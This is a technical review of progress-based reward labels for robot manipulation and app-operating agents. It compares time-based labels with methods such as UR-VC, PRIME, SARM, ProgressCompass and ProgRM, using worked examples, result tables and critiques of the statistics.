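Interpolation again assumes steady progress, so the target can still rise while the agent drops an object between two familiar states. The targets also ignore risk. If a shortcut fails half the time, only the attempts that return to a familiar state get interpolated targets. This favours the successful attempts, much as labels from successes alone favour state A.

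### What normalised time adds to a policy

Zhong and Lee use time labels to train a policy without any reward or practice. Their model predicts how a small change in the robot's command would affect the scene, and how that would in turn affect progress. The policy moves in the direction that raises predicted progress fastest. During training, the researchers adjust the model so that this direction matches the expert's command, and they use time labels to set the progress values.

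| Test | Labels | Their method | Direct imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated tasks | normalised time | 54.3% | 38.1% |
| Picking up a bun of the right colour | normalised time | 21 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Straightening a doll | time remaining | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The simulated result includes an adjustment that waits for the gripper to close properly. Without it, success was 51.5%. Applying the approach to a much stronger existing policy gave 97.1% success, compared with 97.3% for the original policy.

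The time labels seem to contribute very little of the gain. A model trained on them alone succeeded once in 2,000 simulated episodes. Adding progress prediction to direct imitation raised average success by only 0.3 percentage points. Removing the labels from one version of the new method lowered success from 43.5% to 38.6%, but it also changed when the model began learning actions. In comparisons that corrected for this, Zhong and Lee found that the labels had no consistent benefit for control. The improvement comes mainly from training the direction of rising progress to match the expert's actions.

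The labels were more useful for telling whether an attempt was going well. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the final progress estimate was higher for the success 84% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained without time labels. Five seconds into an attempt, the figures were 78% and 56%. Each model estimated progress on its own attempts, which makes the comparison less exact.

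Even with the labels, 30% of failed attempts at some point came within a tenth of the value for a finished task. Zhong and Lee warn that the model may be judging progress by how far the arm has moved through its usual motion instead of by what has happened to the objects. Their demonstrations did little to teach it the difference, since in a successful recording the arm and the objects reach their final positions together.

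## Cloth folding: demonstrations in which the task goes backwards

A robot's arm can continue its usual motions while the condition of the cloth it is holding gets worse. Zhao and colleagues show a recording in which a two-armed robot smooths a garment, then a grasp slips and the wrinkles return. The recording still ends with a folded garment, so its time-based progress label keeps rising through the slip. Their method, UR-VC, corrects such labels by looking up similar moments in other recordings.

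### Two errors in the same label

The slip is an error within one recording. The second error occurs across recordings, when the same cloth state gets different labels, as with the flat and crumpled shirts earlier. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), an account of training a robot to fold T-shirts, gives the example of a shirt that is fully flat at frame 200 of one demonstration and at frame 800 of another.

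Dividing by T removes a difference in speed only when it is uniform throughout the demonstration. It does not help when an operator struggles to flatten the shirt and then folds it quickly. This unevenness is common among beginners, whose first recordings Hugging Face describes as slow and full of failed attempts.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a model may learn to predict these differences from irrelevant cues such as the fabric's texture. For instance, if the operator who was slow at flattening mostly used striped shirts, the model could reduce its error by predicting higher progress for striped shirts.

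### Why every action gets H/T

Suppose someone wants to use time labels to pick out the good actions in a recording. The obvious measure is how much the label rises over the next H steps:

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T.

The position t cancels, so the result is the same everywhere in the recording.

Zhao and colleagues took their cloth recordings from a dataset released with *χ₀* (Yu, Sima and colleagues, 2026), a project on robots that handle garments. The dataset's description page, *χ₀ (KAI0)*, lists 3,055 flatten-and-fold demonstrations totalling about 42 hours, or roughly 50 seconds each. The table compares two invented recordings, a fast one of 25 seconds and a slow one of 100 seconds, using a horizon of two seconds.

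| During two seconds, the robot | Fast recording | Slow recording |
|---|---|---|
| smooths out a wrinkle | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| holds still | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| loses its grip and crumples the cloth | +0.08 | +0.02 |

The fast operator's slip receives four times as much reward as the slow operator's best move. Marking the top 20% of frames by reward as good would select every frame of the shortest recordings, including the slips.

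Short recordings of recoveries would make this worse. The same dataset has 3,457 of them, averaging about 14 seconds. If progress ran from 0 to 1 in each recording, two seconds of recovery would add about 0.15. These recordings make up nearly a quarter of the total hours, so they alone could fill most of the top fifth.

Correcting for length does not rescue the measure. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, a paper on towel folding, multiply each gain in progress by L/L̄, where L is the length of the recording and L̄ is the average length in the dataset. They apply this to progress estimates that can fall as well as rise. Applied to raw time labels, it gives

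(H/L) × (L/L̄) = H/L̄,

which is the same for every action in every recording. The bias towards fast operators disappears, but nothing is left to rank actions by.

### How UR-VC corrects a label

UR-VC relies on similar cloth states appearing in many recordings. One operator may slip and reach a half-flattened shirt late, but others reach it without slipping, and their labels show how far through the task that state usually occurs.

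The method uses an image encoder called SigLIP-2 to turn each frame into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that similar images have similar embeddings. For a frame with time label g, it then searches each of the other recordings for the most similar frame whose label is within 0.3 of g. It discards matches with a similarity below 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The corrected label is the average time label of the remaining matches. If none remain, the frame keeps its original label.

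Here is an invented case. Just after a slip, a frame has the label 0.60, so matches must have labels between 0.30 and 0.90.

| Other recording | Label of best match in the band | Similarity | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.48 | 0.93 | yes |
| C | 0.36 | 0.92 | yes |
| D | 0.70 | 0.84 | no |

The corrected label is (0.42 + 0.48 + 0.36)/3 = 0.42. If the frame before the slip had a corrected label of 0.55, the corrected label falls by 0.13 across the slip, whereas the raw label rose.

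A reward model trained on time labels also moves towards the average label for each observation, but UR-VC estimates that average by lookup, with no further training. Taking one match per recording matters because neighbouring frames share a timing error. At 30 frames per second, a three-second pause would otherwise contribute 90 nearly identical matches.

The limit of 0.3 stops UR-VC from mixing early and late moments that look alike, but it also restricts how much the method can correct. Suppose a half-flattened shirt is usually labelled between 0.2 and 0.6, but one operator reaches that state at 0.8 after several slips. UR-VC ignores matches labelled below 0.5, so it lowers the label only to about 0.55, although the typical label is 0.40.

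With 150 recordings in the cloth data, 98% of frames have a match with a similarity of at least 0.90 in another recording. With about 10,000 recordings, 99.9% do. Zhao and colleagues also show retrieved frames that are at the same folding stage even though the garments have different colours.

### How much progress loss the correction finds

After correction, 13.4% of frames in the 150 recordings show progress loss. Zhao and colleagues define this here as a fall of more than 0.02 in the label over the next 5% of the recording, or about 1.7 seconds. The corrected labels still correlate with time at 0.98, so the method keeps the overall order of each demonstration and makes mostly small local changes.

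Zhao and colleagues had no independent measure of the cloth's true progress, so the 13.4% may include false alarms. The raw label always rises by 0.05 over 5% of a recording, and a frame counts as a loss if the correction lowers that change by more than 0.07. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.045 in each estimate would make roughly 13% of frames count as losses even if there were no real setbacks. A correlation of 0.98 is compatible with errors of that size. Estimates taken less than two seconds apart probably share much of their error, which would reduce the false alarms, but nobody has measured by how much.

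The corrected curves become about a third smoother as the number of recordings grows from 50 to about 10,000, which suggests that some of the ups and downs in smaller sets are noise from having too few matches.

### Did better labels produce a better robot?

Zhao and colleagues marked the 20% of frames with the largest corrected gains as positive and trained a policy with advantage conditioning, the method from π*0.6 that gives the policy labels showing which recorded actions were good. They compared it with a policy trained the same way on the same data but without advantage labels. Each policy made 180 attempts to flatten and fold short-sleeved garments, 30 on each of six table surfaces.

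| Table surface | Successes without advantage labels | Successes with UR-VC |
|---|---|---|
| bare table | 27 | 29 |
| beige cloth | 21 | 22 |
| blue-grey cloth | 15 | 13 |
| light-yellow cloth | 19 | 27 |
| light-grey cloth | 23 | 24 |
| khaki cloth | 26 | 27 |
| Total out of 180 | 131 | 142 |

The success rates are 72.8% and 78.9%, a gap of 6.1 percentage points that chance could produce at this sample size. A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 15 points better. Eight of the 11 additional successes came from a single tablecloth. Detecting a true difference of this size 80% of the time would take around 770 attempts per policy.

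The test also treats the attempts as independent, although only one policy was trained with each labelling scheme. Training twice with the same scheme can produce policies of different quality, and more attempts with one policy do not measure that variation.

Even a clear win would not have shown that corrected labels are better than raw ones, because the baseline used neither. The improvement might have come from using any advantage labels at all, or from learning from faster demonstrations. Corrected labels still climb from near 0 to near 1 in each recording, so their average increase over a fixed horizon is still close to H/T, and the top fifth would still come disproportionately from fast operators. A third policy trained on raw time labels would have helped to separate these explanations.

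### Measuring the distance left to travel

*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) did include raw time labels. It proposes PRIME, which replaces elapsed time with the distance the robot still has to travel. PRIME was built for precise tasks such as putting a peg in a hole, where operators often hesitate, drift or overshoot.

PRIME turns all the recordings into one graph. Each moment is a point in the graph, and each step of a recording links one point to the next. PRIME also links moments from different recordings if the robot is in nearly the same position and the camera images look alike. The length of a link is the distance the robot's tool moves, plus a small amount for movement of the gripper's fingers. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest route from each point to any successful end state. If d is the length of that route, an action lasting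 H steps earns

r = d(now) − d(H steps later).

In this invented example, an operator moves a peg towards a hole 10 cm away, and other recordings include a direct route from every position.

| Step | Distance left afterwards | PRIME's reward | Change in time label |
|---|---|---|---|
| moves towards the hole | 4 cm | +6 | +0.2 |
| hesitates | 4 cm | 0 | +0.2 |
| moves closer | 1 cm | +3 | +0.2 |
| overshoots | 3 cm | −2 | +0.2 |
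| comes back to the hole | 0 cm | +3 | +0.2 |

The robot gets no reward for hesitating because it has not moved. If it overshoots, it loses 2 and gets 2 back when it returns, so the detour gives no net gain.

This depends on the other recordings. In a graph made from this recording alone, the only route to the hole would include the overshoot, so moving past the hole would count as progress. For the same reason, a mistake that every operator makes would still count as progress.

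PRIME's measure is also narrower than progress in general because it counts arm travel. A long, easy reach earns more reward than the last few millimetres of an insertion, and waiting earns none, even when waiting is correct.

### Raw time labels made imitation worse

Wang and colleagues tested PRIME on four tasks with a real robot arm. They used the estimated gain of each action to decide how often to sample it when training the policy. They sampled an action whose gain was at the upper limit about 7.4 times as often as one that made no progress. For the rival methods, they trained a vision-language model to estimate progress and used the same sampling procedure. Each figure below comes from 30 trials. The noisy data includes recordings with several failed insertion attempts.

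| Task | Data | Plain imitation | Linear time labels | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and place an object | noisy | 86.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| | expert | 100.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Peg in hole | noisy | 33.3% | 16.7% | 73.3% |
| | expert | 86.7% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| Peg in hole, harder version | noisy | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| | expert | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Insert a charger | noisy | 10.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
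| | expert | 46.7% | 26.7% | 66.7% |

Linear time labels did worse than plain imitation in all eight rows. In total, plain imitation succeeded 135 times out of 240, linear labels 100 times and PRIME 197 times. The H/T result suggests why. Within a recording, the labels contain no information about which actions were better, so differences in the model's predictions must come from averaging across recordings, from its errors or from the operator's speed. Sampling by those differences can discard useful actions without removing the mistakes.

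A policy trained with a value function modelled on π*0.6 succeeded 143 times, only slightly more often than plain imitation. The comparison tested only part of π*0.6, since the policy did not use advantage conditioning or learn from its own practice. It may also have favoured PRIME, because PRIME's offline rewards seem to come directly from the graph, while the other methods' rewards came from a trained model that could add errors.

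Time labels did better in simulation, where the agent practised with the reward instead of using it to sort recorded actions.

| Reward | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 54.0% | 27.1% |
| Time labels | 60.8% | 31.1% |
| PRIME | 67.4% | 35.3% |

Wang and colleagues deliberately added errors to the demonstrations, and time labels still did better than the sparse reward. A rough sense of direction can help an agent that starts far from the goal. Sorting the actions within a successful recording requires finer judgements, which time labels get wrong. The simulated results are averages over three training runs, and the gap between PRIME and time labels in familiar conditions is about as large as the spread between runs.

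### Checking against setbacks that people marked

*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a second graph method from the same month, which checks for lost progress more directly. The method measures the fewest remaining steps to success instead of the distance. Its graph includes failed attempts, which can connect to a successful ending only through similar states in other recordings. During policy training, it gives zero weight to any stretch of actions that makes too little progress or temporarily loses too much.

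Li and colleagues marked by hand 100 stretches in which a robot or operator lost progress during an attempt that eventually succeeded. Their estimate fell by more than a set threshold in 92 of them. ReWiND, which is trained with time labels, detected none, and three other reward models detected between 48% and 69%. This is better evidence than UR-VC's 13.4%, because people had identified the setbacks independently. But it is incomplete, because Li and colleagues do not report how often the estimate fell when nothing was going wrong. The other models also learned from different kinds of data.

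People can also supply the labels. Mao and colleagues asked annotators to mark short stretches of towel folding as progress, regress or no change, then trained a model to label the rest. An annotator could process 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking the boundaries between stages. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.4% of trials, while plain imitation succeeded in 62.1%. A policy trained with the same labels but without the length correction and accompanying weighting scheme succeeded in 92.3%.

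*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) requires less work because annotators mark only a few moments around each retry. Its model assumes that progress falls before the retry and rises after it. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may not hold for exploratory retries or failed corrections.

### States that look alike but are not

UR-VC and both graph methods depend on recognising when two recordings have reached the same state. Two shirts can look equally flat from above even when one has a crease underneath, and the image does not show the extra work needed to remove it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging cannot correct systematic matching errors.

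A single wrong match has little effect in UR-VC. If an average includes 100 matches, replacing one with a wrong match changes the result by at most 0.006, because all the labels must lie within a band 0.6 wide. A shortest-path search is more fragile because it selects the links that save the most distance, and a false link may be one of them. Every state whose best route uses that link then seems closer to success than it is.

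Wang and colleagues therefore checked their links on the real robot. They took 20 new recordings, which averaged more than 200 links each to the existing data, and had the robot move between the linked states. More than 99.4% of the moves were possible. In the false links they found, a held object had rotated by less than 3 degrees, which could still matter when a peg has to fit a tight hole.

Much of this accuracy comes from comparing the robot's position as well as the images. When Wang and colleagues removed the position check, success fell from 70.0% to 26.7% on the harder peg task and from 96.7% to 53.3% on the drawer task, where it was well below plain imitation. Li and colleagues found a similar problem. When they stopped checking whether the gripper was open or closed, 15.8% of the links between similar states joined a state with an open gripper to one with a closed gripper.

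These checks suit rigid objects, because the position of a peg follows from the position of the gripper holding it. The shape of a shirt is much harder to infer from the position of an arm, and neither graph method has been tested on cloth. UR-VC has been tested on cloth, but it compares only images, so its main protection against false matches is the limit of 0.3 on the difference in time. A tighter limit would exclude more false matches, including some that occur when a scene recurs within a task, but it would also leave more of the operators' timing errors uncorrected.

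## A mirrored task: the same scene at two different times

*Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an extreme case of the recurring-scene problem, using recordings built so that every scene occurs twice. A progress model trained on the time labels of those recordings learned nothing useful.

### What the progress monitor was for

Ye and colleagues' robot runs on a *world action model*, a network that predicts both the robot's next actions and how the scene will change. The model plans a batch of actions at a time, and a robot normally executes a fixed number of them before the model makes a new plan. Ye and colleagues added a small second network, the progress monitor, to decide when the rest of a plan is no longer worth following, so they use progress as a signal to replan rather than as a reward.

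The monitor receives the camera image, the instruction, the next few planned actions, its own previous estimate and the step number. It also has a memory that carries information from one decision to the next. The monitor predicts how complete the task will be after those actions. Its training label at step u is u/T.

The robot then compares the predicted progress per step with the rate it needs to finish on time. Suppose the demonstrations average 200 steps and the robot has reached a progress of 0.40 after 80 steps. It needs to gain 0.60/120 = 0.005 per step to finish by step 200. If the next ten actions are predicted to bring it to 0.46, they gain 0.006 per step and it continues. If they are predicted to bring it only to 0.42, it discards them and replans. A calibration factor adjusts this threshold for each task.

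Time labels were good enough for this job. On a simulated task of opening a microwave, success rose from 53% to 83%. On a real task called "take drinks", success stayed at 90% while the robot called the large model 26.9% less often. On the hardest real task, packing hand cream, success rose from 50% to 63.3%, though that is only four more successes in 30 trials.

### A demonstration followed by its reverse

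For the mirrored test, Ye and colleagues reversed each "take drinks" recording and joined the reversed copy to the end of the original, so the robot completes the task and then appears to undo it. If time runs from 0 to 1 over the joined recording, each scene appears twice, with time labels that add up to 1, such as 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.45 and 0.55.

Suppose a model sees only the image, and let f be its prediction for a scene that appears at t and again at 1 − t. Its squared error over the two appearances is

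(f − t)² + (f − (1 − t))² = 2(f − 0.5)² + 2(t − 0.5)².

Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f = 0.5. This holds for every t, so the best prediction is 0.5 for every scene. The monitor's training used cross-entropy instead of squared error, but cross-entropy is also lowest when the prediction equals the average label, so the result is the same.

A difference reward built on this prediction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for every action. A level reward is 0.5 at every step, so neither reward distinguishes between actions.

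Whether the same scene needs two different labels depends on the goal. If the instruction is only to take the drinks, progress should reach 1 at the turning point and then fall back to 0. The scenes at 0.2 and 0.8 should both be labeled 0.4, and a model could learn that from the image alone. The time labels are then wrong in the second half. The scene needs two different values only if the task also includes putting the drinks back.

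### Did the monitor read the scene or count steps?

The monitor's predictions were erratic and did not correlate with the labels. The labels still rise steadily from start to finish, so the step number alone would have predicted them well, and the monitor had that number as an input. Ye and colleagues conclude that the contradictory images dominated the monitor's training, and that in normal use its estimates depend on the scene rather than a step count.

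The inference is plausible but indirect, because the mirrored test used a separately trained monitor. In ordinary demonstrations, the scene and the step number indicate the same progress, so a monitor trained on those demonstrations could rely on both. A more direct test would keep the image fixed while advancing the step number and check whether the monitor's estimate rose.

They also call the failure structural because no function of the image can fit both labels, but the monitor had more than the image. The image shows how far the recording is from its turning point, and remembering whether the robot has already taken the drinks shows which side of that point it is on. Together these determine the label, so the monitor failed to learn something its inputs contained.

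An earlier experiment had the opposite result. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) replaced every video frame with random noise. Networks without memory predicted 0.5 at every frame, as they should when the image contains no information about the time. Networks with memory learned to count frames, since noise gave them nothing else to learn from. The mirrored images look informative but give conflicting evidence about the time, which may be why the monitor never resorted to counting.

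### Which everyday tasks have this problem

Ye and colleagues say that time labels are valid only if the scene at each point in a demonstration can be distinguished from the scene at every other point. They say that periodic and symmetric tasks violate this condition.

This condition is both too strict and too weak for judging labels. A short pause violates it, even if the same scene is labeled 0.50 and 0.52 and a prediction of 0.51 would be off by only 0.01. The mug that breaks on the floor satisfies it despite having the wrong label, because the condition only tests whether a model can fit the labels from the image, not whether they are right.

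Repetition in the same direction has a different effect from mirroring. If a task consists of n equal repetitions, a point that is a fraction φ of the way through repetition k has the label (k − 1 + φ)/n. Averaged over all the repetitions, this is

(n − 1)/(2n) + φ/n.

The table applies these results to models that see one image at a time.

| Task | What the image shows | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
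| lift a block and return it, three times | the same heights going up and coming down | 0.5 throughout |
| stir a sauce 20 times with no visible change | the same circle of spoon positions | rises from 0.475 to 0.525 in each turn, then drops back |
| put three identical cans in a box, filmed from the gripper | one can at a time | rises from 0.33 to 0.67 for each can, then drops back |
| the same three cans, filmed from above | how many cans are left | can rise from 0 to 1 |
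| wipe up a visible spill | a shrinking spill | can rise from 0 to 1 |

With the gripper camera and a difference reward, an agent earns 0.33 for delivering the first can. It loses 0.33 when it goes back for the second can and only regains it on delivery. The agent therefore gains nothing by continuing after the first can, and with discounting it does better to stop. The view from above removes the problem, so whether a task meets the condition depends on the camera as well as the task. Wiping a table that already looks clean would be as hard to judge as stirring.

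The block task comes from *TaskAnchor* (2026). The robot must also stop after the third lift, although the table looks the same after each one. *IntentVLA* (2026) gives a more natural example, in which a robot cooks bread and plates it. Picking up the bread at the start resembles putting it down at the end, and placing it in the skillet resembles taking it out, so the second half of the task looks much like the first half in reverse.

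### What memory can and cannot repair

History can resolve the ambiguity, because a model that has already processed the first can has the information to identify the next one as the second. It also helps in practice. In *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026), a progress model's average error was highest, at 59.50, when it was given only the current image. On one set of tasks, its error was 49.59 with the first and current images, and 22.73 when it also had the video. If these errors are in percentage points, ambiguity can't fully explain the larger ones, because always answering 50 would give an error of only about 25 on steadily rising progress.

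A model that sees past frames can also estimate progress by counting them, which could reward an agent for waiting. It is most likely to do this when the image contains little information about progress, as in a repeated scene. When de Boer and colleagues used real videos of everyday activities and cooking, no network beat a baseline that only counted frames. Two networks did slightly better than the baseline on videos of gallbladder surgery, where certain instruments appear at certain stages. All of the networks beat it on synthetic videos of a progress bar filling up.

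Large pretrained models have the same tendency. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate progress for each frame of a robot video. When the frames were in order, its estimates rose steadily whether or not the robot succeeded. The researchers therefore shuffled every frame except the first, which they kept in place because many videos look just as plausible backwards. The estimates then distinguished successes from failures.

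Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *RynnValue* how much such measures can matter. Their model predicts the time remaining from eight frames. They test how well it ranks recordings by quality, where a score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.704 when trained on shuffled frames taken at irregular intervals, 0.159 without the shuffling, and 0.207 with regular intervals.

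Shuffling does not help with a mirrored task, however. When two frames are identical, only their order distinguishes them, and shuffling removes that order. A model needs to remember which events have happened without using how long they took, and current models are not good at this. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on real robot videos and found that step-by-step scores matched how far the recording had run more closely than they matched the state of the task.

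### Telling the model which step it is on

*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as the survey of progress rewards, argues that a history is different from the relevant fact in it. Suppose a robot must carry each of several red blocks to a green mat and back, in order from left to right. To judge progress, a model may need to know where the current block came from, which blocks are finished, or whether the robot is about to put a block down or has just done so. The video contains all of this information, but the model has to find it.

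The model may not even receive the frames that show the decisive event. If it gets B frames drawn at random from the t so far, and the event lasted L frames, it misses the event with probability (1 − L/t)^B. A model that gets eight frames out of 600 misses a 10-frame button press 87% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues collected 120 recordings of 24 tasks that need such facts, and divided the recordings by hand into 552 steps. They tested five existing progress models, first with the instruction for the whole task and then with only an instruction for the current step. The table shows the average error on a scale of 0 to 100.

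| Model | Whole task | Current step, true starting point | Current step, model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 17.95 | 4.18 | 16.70 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.59 | 3.43 | 4.66 |
| RoboMeter | 25.42 | 4.91 | 11.39 |
| TOPReward | 30.95 | 6.70 | 9.42 |
| VLAC | 24.43 | 4.50 | 17.13 |

Without help, three of the five did about as badly as always answering 50, or worse. In a task with eight presses of the same button, the estimates settled near a single value when they should have risen in steps.

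Most of the improvement in the second column of errors comes from telling the models their position. The recordings average 4.6 steps, so a program that knew the current step and always guessed its midpoint would be off by only about 25/4.6 = 5.4 points. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude from this column that the models can estimate progress once they have the right context. The last column is a fairer test because each estimate starts where the model ended the previous step, and there the gains range from 7% to 70%.

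### How ProgressCompass keeps track

ProgressCompass automates the step-by-step instructions. It leaves RoboMeter unchanged and adds three general-purpose models around it. For the eight button presses, it works as follows.

1. The *Orienter* looks at the current frame and plans eight steps, one for each press. It describes the next step and the visible change that should follow.
2. RoboMeter scores only the frames since that step began, and its scores suggest a moment when the step may be complete.
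3. The *Verifier* compares frames from the start of the step, the middle and the suggested end. It accepts the step only if the press has newly happened.
4. The *Navigator*, which sees text but no images, records the accepted step and asks the Orienter for the next one.

With K steps in the plan, step k under way and RoboMeter's estimate p for that step, total progress is

(k − 1 + p)/K.

Halfway through the third press, this gives 2.5/8, or about 0.31. The count is kept in a written record of verified events, so waiting beside the button can add at most one eighth unless the Verifier makes a mistake.

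ProgressCompass reduced RoboMeter's average error from 25.4 to 9.3 and raised the rank correlation between estimated progress and time from 0.53 to 0.93. The correlation is weak evidence, since any estimate that always rose with time would score 1. A better test, though a small one, used 15 examples in which the recording did not match the instruction. When the video stopped early, ProgressCompass was off by 7.3 points and RoboMeter alone by 32.7. When the instruction belonged to an unrelated task, ProgressCompass never reported any progress.

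The Verifier checks for a specific visible change that the Orienter describes. Without that description, the error at the end of each step doubled from 8.6 to 17.2, and the number of recordings in which the system got stuck on a step rose from 7 to 40.

Zhang and colleagues tested ProgressCompass on recordings and did not train an agent with it. It takes about 115 seconds per recording, or 40 when it processes five at once, so it is better suited to labelling data than to guiding a robot at every step. It never reopens a step that the Verifier has accepted. If the robot delivers a can and later knocks it out of the box, the can still counts as delivered. Every step counts equally, so in a two-step plan to fetch a cloth and scrub a pan, fetching the cloth would count as half the task.

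## Labels tied to task stages and key steps: SARM and ProgRM

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives each stage of a task a share of progress equal to the share of time it usually takes. People mark where the stages begin and end, and linear interpolation fills in the frames between. Chen, Yu and colleagues developed the method for folding T-shirts, and they warn that time-based labels for a fully flattened shirt can range from 0.2 to 0.8.

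### How SARM sets its labels

The researchers first divided the task into five stages. Annotators then watched each recording from the overhead camera and noted the first and last frame of every stage. If stage k lasts L_k frames in a recording of T frames, its share of progress is

α_k = the average of L_k/T over all recordings.

A frame that is a fraction τ of the way through stage k gets the label

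α_1 + … + α_(k−1) + α_k τ.

Chen, Yu and colleagues measured the shares in this table, but the two recordings are invented. In one, the operator flattens the shirt in 9 seconds, and in the other, the operator struggles with it for 70.

| Stage | Share | Fast recording | Slow recording | t/T at end of stage, fast | t/T at end of stage, slow | SARM label, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the shirt from a pile | 5% | 3 s | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
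| moves it to the centre | 5% | 3 s | 5 s | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| flattens it | 25% | 9 s | 70 s | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| folds it | 55% | 39 s | 50 s | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| puts it in the corner | 10% | 6 s | 10 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flat shirt gets 0.35 in both recordings, where time labels would give it 0.25 and 0.57.

Within a stage, the label still rises at a constant rate, so during flattening it rises as fast for a slipped grip as for a good pull. Chen, Yu and colleagues removed recordings with serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard, but smaller mistakes can remain.

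With SARM's labels, the gain differs between stages of the same recording. Time labels give the slow operator 0.007 per second throughout, while SARM's labels give 0.004 per second for the flattening and 0.011 for the folding, so the bad part of the recording no longer lowers the gain for the good part.

### What SARM's labels did for a robot

Nobody marks the stages while a robot is working, so SARM trains one network to recognise the stage and another to estimate progress within it. On unseen T-shirt demonstrations, its mean squared error was 0.009, against 0.019 for ReWiND, which uses time labels. These are typical errors of about 0.09 and 0.14. For unloading dishes, the mean squared errors were 0.013 and 0.018. SARM has an advantage in these comparisons because the correct answers came from its own labelling rule.

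A fairer test used 36 robot attempts at folding, divided equally among successes, partial successes and failures. SARM put 35 in the right group and ReWiND 27. In one failure, the robot had almost finished when it crumpled the shirt and then put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND gave that ending a high score. On dishes the two methods were nearly equal, with SARM getting 30 right and ReWiND 28.

Chen, Yu and colleagues then used the predictions to decide which demonstrated actions a robot should copy. They weighted each action by the predicted gain in progress over the next 25 actions, a little under a second. An action counted fully if the gain was above 0.01, partly if it was between 0 and 0.01, and not at all if it was negative. They tested each policy 12 times on each task.

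| Training | Folds a flat shirt | Flattens and folds a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| plain imitation, all 200 hours | 1 | 0 |
| plain imitation, only the 20 hours of recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| all 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| all 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Across both tasks, the policy trained with SARM succeeded in 18 of 24 trials, and the one trained with ReWiND succeeded in 9. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50, but the researchers trained only one policy with each reward model.

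Weighting by ReWiND also beat plain imitation on the same data, whereas time labels made imitation worse in the PRIME experiments with pegs and chargers. This may be because time labels favour short recordings, which helps when the collection contains many slow, clumsy ones. On the flat shirt, ReWiND's weights did about as well as discarding every recording longer than two minutes.

The same group later gave up stage-based labels. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, object that SARM needs new annotations for every task. They replace its stages with 21 actions that recur across tasks, such as pulling and pouring, and train a network to recognise them. The progress model receives the recognised action as an input, but its target is

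−(T − t)/T = t/T − 1,

which is the time label moved down by 1. They say that they follow π\*0.6, but π\*0.6 divides by a fixed maximum length for the task, while this formula divides by the length of each recording. The flat shirt would again get a different label in each recording.

Recognising the action still helped, since the mean squared error on ten tasks rose from 0.020 to 0.034 without it. Weighting demonstrations by the new model raised success at folding flat shorts from 1 to 6 out of 12, and at cleaning a whiteboard from 4 to 10 out of 20. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did not compare the new model with one trained on stage-based labels, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by returning to t/T.

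### Finding key steps without annotators

Each action on a phone screen is a separate tap, scroll or piece of typing, so a program can compare the actions in different runs. *PROGRM* (2025) uses this to label progress for language-model agents that operate apps. It objects to t/T because agents explore and take useless actions, which it calls "hollow" steps. It also aims to give failed runs credit for what they achieved.

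The method, ProgRM, starts from several successful runs of one task. Suppose the task is to bookmark an article about baking bread, and two runs succeeded:

- Run A: tap the search box, type "bake bread", scroll down, open the article, tap the bookmark.
- Run B: tap the search box, type "bake bread", open the article, wait, tap the bookmark.

The program finds their longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions that both runs contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it has four actions, because the scroll and the wait each occur in only one run. ProgRM calls this list a *recipe*. ProgRM groups two runs together if their common subsequence is more than 60% as long as the shorter run (here it is 80%), so very different routes to the goal get separate recipes. Typed text counts as a partial match if the wording is similar.

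To label another run, the program picks the recipe that the run completes most fully. The action that matches position κ in a recipe of n actions gets the label κ/n. Every other action keeps the label of the key step before it. The agent gets a difference reward over k steps,

r_t = p_t − p_(t−k),

with k = 1 in the main experiments. An agent receives the gain that a trained model predicts, but the labels themselves show which steps should earn nothing.

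| Action | t/T | ProgRM label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| taps the search box | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| types "bake bread" | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| scrolls down | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0 |
| scrolls back up | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| opens the article | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| waits | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0 |
| taps the bookmark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Time labels would give 0.14 to each of the two scrolls and to the wait. If the agent had scrolled until it ran out of steps, the run would have failed with a label of 0.50 because the agent had completed the search.

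With k = 3, the first scroll would earn 0.50, because progress was 0 three steps earlier. In the experiments, raising k from 1 to 3 lowered success from 62% to 54%.

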